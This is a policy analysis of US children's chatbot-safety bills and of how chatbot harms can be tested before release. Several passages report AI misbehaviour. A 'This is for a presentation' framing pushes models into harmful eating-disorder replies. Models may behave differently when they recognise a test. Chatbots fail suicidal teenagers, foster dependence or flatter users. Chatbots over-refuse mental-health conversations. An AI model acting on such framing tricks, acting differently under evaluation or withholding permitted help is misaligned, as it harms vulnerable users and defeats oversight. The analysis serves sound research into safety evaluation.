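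The bill's wording adds to the confusion. One section requires companies to "submit to" an evaluation within three months, while another requires them to complete it within the periods set out in Section 5(h), which does not exist. The bill also refers to a right to sue under Section 10, although it has only nine sections. Legislative lawyers would correct the numbering, but legislators would still have to choose a workable timetable.

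SB 1119, a California bill on children's chatbots, used a better order by requiring rules for auditors before any audits. A mid-2026 version, summarised in a California Legislature committee analysis, gave the attorney general until 1 January 2028 to write the rules and made the first audits due within 180 days after the rules came out. FLI's bill could likewise require certification only after the rules for it are published, and until then let companies release new chatbots if they file their own test results.

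### Counting the evaluations

The model bill requires a new evaluation after "any substantive change" to the chatbot or its underlying model. Its examples include changes to model weights, content policies and safety filters, with no minimum size, so even small updates seem to count despite the word "substantive". On that reading, a company that updates its model every two weeks would need 26 evaluations a year.

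It is also unclear whether the company must wait for the result before releasing the update. If it must, and an evaluation takes four weeks, the company could release at most 13 versions a year. Urgent safety fixes would have to wait too. If someone discovered on Monday that a certain phrase made the chatbot describe suicide methods, engineers might have a filter ready on Tuesday, but children would remain exposed until an evaluator approved it.

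The number of evaluations grows quickly because many businesses build their chatbots on the same model, and each business counts as an operator with its own duty. If 1,000 businesses in a state used one model and its developer updated it every two weeks, the businesses would need a total of 26,000 evaluations a year. With a roster of five evaluators, each would have to complete 100 a week.

The bill also bars an evaluator from serving the same company for more than two consecutive "cycles", a term it does not define. If each evaluation is a cycle, the company would have to change evaluators every four weeks, and each new one would have to learn the product from the beginning.

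Pre-agreed plans like those the FDA uses for medical software would solve most of this. A company could have a full evaluation every year and for each major new model. For ordinary updates, it could rerun an automated set of crisis conversations. It could release urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterwards. If the company in the example released three major models a year, it would need at most four full evaluations and 23 automated ones. A business that built its chatbot on a certified model could rely on the developer's certificate unless it changed the safety settings.

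### Penalties that start high

The state attorney general could ask a court for at least $7,500 for each negligent violation, $25,000 for each knowing one and $50,000 for one that harms a minor. The bill puts these figures in brackets, so each state can choose its own. If the violation is "structural", a term the bill does not define, each affected minor counts as a separate violation.

A company that knowingly released an uncertified chatbot to 50,000 minors would owe at least $1.25 billion, while the GUARD Act's criminal fine is at most $250,000 per offence. Even the largest companies would take the state's penalty seriously. But the amounts are minimums, so a judge could not go below them for a trivial breach. A company that was a week late with its yearly evaluation through carelessness could owe $375 million for the same 50,000 minors. A low minimum and a high maximum would let the court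 distinguish between the two companies.

Under the counting rule, a company that never asked for users' ages might also owe less, because it would know of fewer minors. The bill defines a minor as someone the company "actually knows" is under 18, which includes anyone who gives such an age when opening an account or mentions being in eighth grade in a chat. Families could also sue, individually or together, for their actual losses or at least $7,500 per violation.

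### The SAFE KIDS Act: audits after release

The SAFE KIDS Act would rely on yearly audits instead of a certificate. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* requires a company to assess the risks to children before it offers them a chatbot, and again before it releases "a materially different feature or version". That trigger is much more practical than the one in FLI's bill. The company must also adopt measures that reasonably reduce the risks, and publish a child safety policy. But the company writes the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to approve it before release.

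Once a year, an independent auditor would open test accounts, try to make the chatbot misbehave and judge whether its safeguards work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would set the auditing standards. The bill gives the FTC no deadline for setting them, even though it would take effect 180 days after becoming law. This is a milder version of the timing problem in FLI's bill.

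A bad audit result would not take a chatbot off the market. The FTC would have to show that the company had broken one of the bill's other rules, such as the one against knowingly or recklessly offering children a chatbot that encourages suicide. It could then seek a court order and $1,000 per violation for each user, or $10,000 for wilful sexual exploitation or wilfully false information. A dangerous chatbot could reach children for a year before an auditor looked at it, but auditors would see how it behaves after months of real use and updates, which testers can only try to predict before release.

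FLI's bill would make the full evaluation reports public. The SAFE KIDS Act would keep them confidential, but the company would publish a summary with trade secrets and security details removed, and the FTC would add a short summary to a public registry. A full public report could show teenagers the exact phrases that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, while a vague summary wouldn't help a parent choose between two products. Legislators could instead require evaluators to publish each chatbot's failure rate in each category but keep the test conversations secret.

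The SAFE KIDS Act also lets the FTC accept a comparable audit under state or foreign law, or an "independent certification". This would spare companies from repeating work, but an industry body could create a lenient certification and ask the FTC to accept it.

### The CHATBOT Act: parents as the safeguard

On 28 April 2026, Curtis and Schiff also joined Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in introducing the CHATBOT Act. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account and would require a parent's consent for a teenager to open an account. Safety settings would default to the most protective level. With a family account, a parent could limit the child's time, turn off rewards and notifications, and read every conversation.

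The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists six main provisions, none of which requires a company to test its chatbot. Two government bodies would study the effects on children and report on whether companies comply, but neither would examine a product before release. The bill suits families whose parents have time to adjust the settings and read the alerts, but it does less for a child whose parents are absent or are the reason the child is asking for help.

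The bill also has two large gaps. Companies would not have to verify anyone's age, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 30 might get none of the protections unless other evidence showed that the user was a child. And the bill covers only services that provide a chatbot as their "primary function", which could exclude a chatbot inside a social network, even though many children would first use one there.

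The CHATBOT Act has advanced further than the SAFE KIDS Act. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) recorded in late August that the CHATBOT Act had passed committee, and its list of advancing bills did not include the SAFE KIDS Act. The text may still change. The sponsors told reporters in April that AI companies had seen the bill and that they expected to make edits (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

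### What states have enacted

States have moved faster than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year. By late August, Gluck and Fryc had listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states.

Many of these laws regulate what a chatbot must do in a conversation but leave the company to make sure it does. California's SB 243, from 2025, is typical. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, to remind minors that they are talking to AI and to prevent sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska and several other states have similar rules on suicidal users. A company can formally comply with a procedure that works badly, and the state may not find out until a family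 sues.

Utah's HB 452, from 2025, rewards companies for testing chatbots that offer mental-health support. A company gains a legal defence in certain cases if, among other things, licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot and the company tests that it poses no greater risk than a human therapist. The comparison with a therapist is sensible because it doesn't demand perfection. But the defence only matters to companies that fear being sued, and a general chatbot that many people use for emotional support may not count as a mental-health chatbot.

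California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either work out every user's age or give everyone minors' protections. Companies must also assess the risks before new releases, according to *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026).

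Independent auditors will check whether companies comply and send their findings to the attorney general, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill. It is less clear what the auditors will examine. Under the August text of the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, a child safety audit assesses a company's "internal controls, processes, and systems". An auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedure for suicidal users without checking whether the procedure helps them. The SAFE KIDS Act is stronger here because it explicitly requires auditors to test what the chatbot writes.

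| Measure | Before release | Outside check | Who sees the results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI for Kids Act | An evaluator must certify the chatbot | The same evaluation, repeated yearly and after changes | Everyone | Model bill; no known state sponsor |
| SAFE KIDS Act | The company assesses the risks | Yearly audit, including test conversations | The FTC; the public gets summaries | Introduced in the Senate |
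| CHATBOT Act | No testing | None for individual chatbots | Not applicable | Passed committee |
| Adam's Law (California) | The company assesses the risks | Audits of compliance | The state attorney general | Signed in September 2026 |

Adam's Law shows which testing duties can win broad support. The Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and OpenAI backed it. OpenAI and the children's charity Common Sense Media had already proposed independent audits in January, in a California ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Kandi Parsons, a technology lawyer, who explains that companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. Companies would be less willing to support certification before release, because it could delay a product they think is ready.

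In the spring, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, opposed an early version of the bill unless legislators amended it, though it called the bill an important step in the right direction (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). A committee analysis from the California Legislature also listed the Children's Advocacy Institute among the opponents. Elsewhere, McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) found that technology companies were trying to get states to write chatbot rules that left out some of their key products.

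### The case against these laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies, thinks many of these bills repeat the mistakes of social media regulation. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) does not name FLI's bill, but most of its objections apply to it.

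ITIF's best argument is that a broad duty to protect children from "harm" is so vague that it invites expensive lawsuits, and companies may respond by blocking useful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. FLI's supporters could reply that the agency's published standards would tell companies what the tests require. That answers the objection for the tests but not for the bill's duty of care, under which meeting the standards is only a minimum. Because the bill defines harm to include emotional, developmental and economic harm, a cautious company could pass the evaluation and still refuse to discuss depression with teenagers. The standards should therefore also count an unhelpful refusal as a failure.

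A second complaint is that legislators treat all chatbots alike, although companion chatbots simulate a relationship and general assistants mostly don't. ITIF is right that a shop's customer-service chatbot doesn't need a suicide test, and both federal bills exempt such products. The argument is much weaker for general assistants. ITIF cites research finding that one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and the chatbot in Adam Raine's case was ChatGPT. Exempting every chatbot not sold as a companion would leave out the ones that many teenagers use most.

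ITIF also objects to checking every user's age, because adults would have to give up personal information or their anonymity. It would rather have parents mark a child's phone or computer once, so that the device signals to each app that the user is a minor. This objection hardly applies to FLI's bill, which doesn't require age checks. It applies more to the SAFE KIDS Act, which requires companies to treat every user as a child until they have verified otherwise, although the bill allows them to use a signal from the device's operating system or app store. Such rules are also likely to face free-speech challenges.

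FLI's bill would bar companies from optimising chatbots to agree with minors or keep them talking. ITIF objects that flattery is hard to define and that people like it, citing a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice. But that finding supports regulation, because if children prefer a chatbot that gives them bad advice, competition alone won't fix the problem. The difficulty of defining flattery is a better objection, though an evaluator could partly avoid it by testing whether the chatbot agrees with specific dangerous statements, such as a user's claim that nobody would miss them.

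ITIF prefers better parental controls, more research and standards written by the industry over mandates. Under FLI's bill, by contrast, a company could not prove that it took enough care just by following industry standards. ITIF doesn't reject testing altogether, though. It praises Utah's clause comparing a chatbot with a human therapist, and it thinks a chatbot that has not been shown to be capable of handling suicidal users should face tighter limits on those conversations. A narrow testing law for crisis conversations might therefore attract some critics of a broad one, though their support would not show whether the tests can predict real harm.

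### Who would test the chatbots, and who would pay them?

FLI's evaluators would need expertise in AI safety testing, child safety and data privacy. Few organisations have all three, so the agency would probably have to assemble teams. AI safety groups know how to break a model's safeguards but rarely employ child psychologists, while university clinics understand children but have little experience of testing models. Accounting firms can inspect records and manage large numbers of audits, but they would have to hire experts on both chatbots and children. Common Sense Media already rates the risks of chatbots for young people, but the agency would have to decide whether the organisation's joint campaign with OpenAI disqualified it from evaluating ChatGPT.

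How testers are paid may matter as much as their expertise. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

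FLI's bill copies two of those features. Someone other than the company assigns the evaluator, and a fund pays the evaluator. But the bill doesn't require the assignment to be random, so an official could send a favoured company to a lenient evaluator. It also has no rechecks, in which a second team could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. These would expose evaluators who are too strict or too lenient. A chatbot's effect on a child is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecks would matter even more for chatbots.

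The bill's conflict-of-interest rule is too narrow. It bars evaluators from having financial ties to the company they evaluate, but not from working for that company's main competitor or from accepting a consulting contract from the company the day after certifying its chatbot.

The SAFE KIDS Act goes too far in the other direction on auditor independence. It bars auditors from taking money from any chatbot provider during the audit or in the three years before it, yet it requires the company to pay for the audit. Read literally, the Act would make an auditor collect its fee afterwards and then wait three years before auditing any chatbot company again. If 30 companies needed a yearly audit and each auditor took one company at a time, the country would need at least 90 auditors. The rule would also exclude the accounting firms that audit Google's and Microsoft's finances, and perhaps researchers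 who have accepted free access to a model.

Combining the two bills would work better than either alone. A public fund would pay the evaluators, and its fees would not count as a conflict of interest. Evaluators could take no other money from any chatbot company for two years before or after an evaluation. According to the California Legislature's summary, a mid-2026 version of SB 1119 would also have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. That penalty gives evaluators a strong reason not to lie, but the offence should cover only statements they know to be false, or careful people will refuse the work.

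States could build on rules that California adopted in the same month as Adam's Law. The governor's office describes them as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Smaller states might struggle to afford a system of their own. Even in California, the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected "major" yearly costs just for the attorney general to publish a report on companies' audits, under an early version of the bill analyzed in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). If all 50 states adopted FLI's bill separately, a chatbot updated every two weeks would need 1,300 evaluations a year. States could avoid most of these evaluations by sharing a roster of evaluators and accepting one another's certificates.

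## Can a chatbot's harms be measured before release?

The value of a certificate depends on the tests behind it. Before a chatbot goes on sale, evaluators can send it scripted messages and ask clinicians to score the replies. They can also run simulated-user tests, in which another AI model plays a person in a longer conversation, or randomised trials, in which volunteers use the chatbot and researchers measure how they feel. Only a trial measures the effects on people, because the other two methods assess only the chatbot's replies.

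### Scripted questions

In one widely cited test, McBain and colleagues asked each of three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had sorted the questions by risk. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* Chatbots did much worse at intermediate risk, where the same question might come from a student or from someone in danger.

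Results also depend on how the tester accesses the chatbot. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares public apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that businesses use to build their own products. Chatbots directly answered 24.8% of very-high-risk questions through the API but only 4.6% in the apps, presumably because companies add instructions and filters to their apps. A certificate for a developer's own app therefore shouldn't cover another business's chatbot built on the same model unless that chatbot has the same protections.

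Scripted tests become less useful as models improve. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reran four published tests on newer models, and every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests. A model that looks safe can still give harmful replies after a small change of wording. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to requests about eating disorders, harmful replies rose from 58% to 83% for GPT-5.1 and from 35% to 80% for DeepSeek V3.

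A chatbot can also score well and still be unhelpful. Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, gave few direct answers to dangerous questions, but it also answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions directly, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice.

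### Simulated conversations

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is probably the most detailed test of chatbots' potential harms to teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 situations, and an OpenAI model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges. At key moments the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, so the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. This produced 983 variants and, across 18 chatbots, 32,555 conversations. A second AI model scored the chatbots' replies against 22 criteria.

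The researchers ran the test with and without standing instructions that told the chatbot its user was a teenager and asked it to put safety first.

| Type of failure | No instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
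| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

Instructions worked well against the conduct they described, but they didn't make the chatbots better at detecting hints. Without the instructions, failures on diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal.

The headline figure of 43.3% is easy to misread because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion in a situation if it failed in any of that situation's roughly nine variants. A chatbot with an independent 6% chance of failing each variant would fail in about 43% of situations (1 − 0.94^9 ≈ 0.43). When Mock and colleagues compared teenagers who accepted outside help with those who declined it, the failure rates were 19.9% and 23.7%. A statutory requirement of "a failure rate below 5%" could mean very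 different things unless the law specifies how to count failures.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated people with five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, replies were most worrying for users with psychosis or mania. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. The researchers told the simulated users to provoke a failure, so the test is good at finding weaknesses but can't show how often they cause trouble in ordinary use.

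Testers also have to decide how to score a reply that is only partly good. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that a model may urge a user to seek support while helping to write a farewell note, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A test that checked only for mention of a crisis line would pass that reply. The scoring scheme in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) avoids this by letting a judge mark the same reply as both harmful and protective.

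### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users are usually too easy to talk to. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, had seven simulators attempt the same tasks as people in 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also generally revealed more about themselves and gave more praise. In the customer-service tasks of *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "please" or an apology, compared with 20% of people's messages. A distressed teenager who types a few words and leaves out the important part would be a harder test for a chatbot than the simulated users in either study.

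*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared how real and simulated users react when a chatbot disagrees or agrees with them. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges to their position and 8.2% of endorsements. One OpenAI model playing the user pushed back after 27.1% of each. It mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. That is a serious flaw when testing how chatbots respond to delusions, because a deluded user defends a false belief. Another OpenAI model and two Claude models came closer to real users, so an evaluator has to check each simulator separately.

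*SAFE-Teen* partly avoids Huang's problem because the researchers decided when the simulated teenager would push back, but they still don't know how often real teenagers do. Clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no adolescents checked the messages. Asking a few hundred teenagers to tell real messages from simulated ones would be a cheap improvement.

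Data from real chats also helps. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from users' chats, which it used to make its simulated users more lifelike. DelusionEval (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives models the earlier messages from real conversations of people who reported psychological harm, and tests what the models write next. The test can't show whether a new model would have let the conversation get that far, because a different chatbot wrote the earlier replies. A testing law could require companies to share this kind of material with evaluators under strict privacy rules.

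### Long conversations and models that recognise a test

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). That October, the company reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI still called it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that emerges only over time.

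Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that replies became more worrying as conversations went on. This was probably due in part to the study's design, since the simulated users kept pressing until the chatbot failed or they ran out of turns. But in a 2026 study of delusional conversations, reported by 404 Media, the safer models grew more cautious as the chat lengthened.

The conversations in both big simulations were much shorter than those in the best-known lawsuits. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped after ten turns and Mock and colleagues after 20, while Megan Garcia's son had talked to his chatbot for months. Evaluators can test long conversations without waiting months, because two AI models can exchange several hundred messages in an afternoon. Evaluators can also load a long invented history into the chatbot's memory before the test.

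A chatbot might also behave better because it recognises a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot identified the audit, and human raters called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model could behave differently in a test without writing that it had noticed one. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. After release, an evaluator could compare test results with the chatbot's replies to similar messages from real users, and investigate further if the chatbot had behaved much better in the tests.

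### Trials with people

In one of the largest trials of ordinary chatbot use, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. They registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

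Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Only the differences between the assigned chatbot versions are good evidence of cause, and those were small.

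Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, solved part of this problem by assigning the dose. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they altered the internals of an open-weight model to control how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults talk to the model at one of five settings every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation.

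At first, people rated the relationship-seeking settings 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Those settings also made people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A regulator could use this design to test a feature such as simulated affection within a month. The results are also a reason not to rely on users' first impressions, which companies often use to train and compare models.

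The Therabot trial instead aimed to treat people who were already ill. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The FDA's advisers doubted that a waiting list was a fair comparison, and newer trials have used other comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and questionnaires alone. In an experiment described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness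 more than texting with an AI companion.

The most useful comparison for a testing law is between a new version of a chatbot and the one it would replace. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial of this type, in which 160 people used either a generative version of Woebot or the older scripted version for two weeks. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which version each person was using.

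The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of comparison group. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a trial of AI-supported therapy, 37% of the chatbot group and 38% of the control group reported an adverse health event. Both rates were high because the count included injuries, infections and stress at work. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found no study that defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot. A law that requires trials should define the term, for example as new suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt or admission to a psychiatric ward.

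### How many people would a trial need?

The rarer the harm, the larger the trial. For an outcome that people either have or don't have, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the share of people affected in the comparison group and p₂ is the share in the group with the new chatbot. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The 1.960 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

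If 4% of people would have suicidal thoughts during the trial without the chatbot and 5% would with it, the term in brackets is (0.04 × 0.96) + (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0859. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.01², gives 859, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 6,700 people per group.

| What the test should detect | Change | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mishandled crisis messages in simulated tests | 2% to 0.5% | 860 conversations |
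| Twice as many people with suicidal thoughts | 4% to 8% | 550 people |
| A quarter more people with suicidal thoughts | 4% to 5% | 6,700 people |
| A fifth more suicide deaths in a year | 14 to 16.8 per 100,000 | 3.1 million people |

The test in the first row uses simulated conversations, so it could be run cheaply in an afternoon. A trial to detect a doubling of suicidal thoughts is also manageable. The trial in the third row would need about 13,500 people, almost four times as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their two trials together. Paying participants would alone cost $1.35 million at the $100 each that OpenAI and MIT paid. If 11% of people dropped out, as in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the researchers would have to start with about 15,000. A large company could afford this once a year for a major new model, but not for an update every two weeks.

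Small trials can miss large harms. With about 105 people per group, the Therabot trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suicidal thoughts only if the share of people having them rose from 4% to about 15%. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* notes that the Therabot researchers reported no adverse events. If none of n people is harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, or almost 3% for 106 people.

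A trial before release can't measure a chatbot's effect on suicide deaths, because it would need to enrol more than six million people for a year, and no company could do that for a product that isn't yet on sale. These deaths can only be monitored after release. The same is true of rare psychotic episodes and of dependence that takes a year to develop.

The declaration's wording is a problem because it calls for companies to test for "increased suicidal ideation". That is a change in people, so a literal reading would require the 13,500-person trial. A statute could instead require tests of how the chatbot replies to suicidal users. These tests are practical before every release, but they measure replies rather than harm, and nobody seems to have shown how many fewer people come to harm when a chatbot's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. Data practices and deceptive selling, two of the model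 state bill's categories, are easier to test because evaluators can inspect them without recruiting anyone.

### Minors and people in crisis

A trial that recruited people already at risk would need fewer participants. Headway, a company with a network of therapists, found that 18.6% of 189,225 new patients reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. If a chatbot raised that share by a quarter, to 23.25%, a trial of such patients could detect the rise with about 1,200 people per group instead of 6,700.

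Researchers usually leave the people at greatest risk out of trials, because an ethics committee would not let them give suicidal teenagers, for example, a chatbot expected to cause harm. It might let them compare a chatbot that teenagers already use with a version that everyone expects to be safer, since joining the trial would leave nobody worse off. The researchers would also need to agree beforehand on a rule for stopping early if one group did clearly worse.

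Human supervision makes trials with vulnerable people easier to defend. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, set up a system in which clinicians oversee a chatbot's suicide screening and take over when necessary. In a smaller pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. As with Therabot, though, good results under supervision may not carry over to people who use the chatbot alone.

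Trials with minors will also tend to recruit teenagers whose parents already know about their self-harm. Researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and teenagers often hide self-harm because they fear that someone will tell their parents. Simulated teenagers are therefore likely to remain the main evidence on secretive users before release, so it is even more important to check that the simulations are realistic.

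### Where to set the pass mark

A pass mark of 100% would be meaningless because experts disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the clinicians who reviewed replies for the company agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the AI judge's scores matched an individual clinician's slightly better than two clinicians' scores matched each other, but neither match was close.

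An AI judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 2% of messages, and the judge catches 90% of the bad replies but also fails 5% of the good ones. The measured failure rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the highest failure rate allowed were 3%, the chatbot would fail only because of the judge's errors. Clinicians should therefore reread the replies that the judge fails, and a sample of those it passes, before anyone refuses a certificate.

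Averages can also hide a group that the chatbot harms. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer, and 10,000 distressed people use it.

| Users | Bad replies, old version | Bad replies, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 lonely or anxious people | 4% (380) | 2% (190) |
| 500 people with delusions | 10% (50) | 30% (150) |
| All 10,000 | 4.3% (430) | 3.4% (340) |

The new version passes any test based on the average, although it is three times as bad for people with delusions. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because warmth and agreement comfort most people and can also strengthen a false belief.

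A statute could set two kinds of limit. For gross failures, such as giving a child instructions for suicide, it could set a fixed maximum close to zero, whatever good the chatbot does elsewhere. For everything else, a new version would have to do at least about as well as the old one for each group separately, with unhelpful refusals counted as failures. A company with no old version could compare its chatbot with the median of certified chatbots. If evaluators check 20 groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck alone (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64), so they should rerun any failed group with fresh conversations before deciding.

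This could stop a company from helping 9,500 people in order to protect 500, although the company could often do both, for instance by keeping the old behaviour when a user shows signs of delusion. If it can't, an elected legislature rather than an evaluator should decide how to weigh one group's benefit against the other's harm, because that is a moral decision.

### What companies can see after release

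OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. These figures estimate how many people in difficulty talk to the chatbot, not how many it helped or harmed, and OpenAI warns that they could change significantly as its methods improve.

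In the same announcement, OpenAI reported measurements of an update to GPT-5 both on difficult test conversations and in real traffic, which allows a rare check on whether tests predict real behaviour. The first column below is calculated from the company's test scores.

| Topic | Fall in unwanted replies, tests | Fall in unwanted replies, real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
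| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change every time but overestimated the improvement on two of the three topics. OpenAI may have tuned the model towards situations like those in its tests, or ordinary conversations may have left less room for improvement. The company defined the unwanted replies and measured them itself, so an outside auditor should repeat the comparison. Still, the comparison is better evidence for testing before release than any simulation alone.

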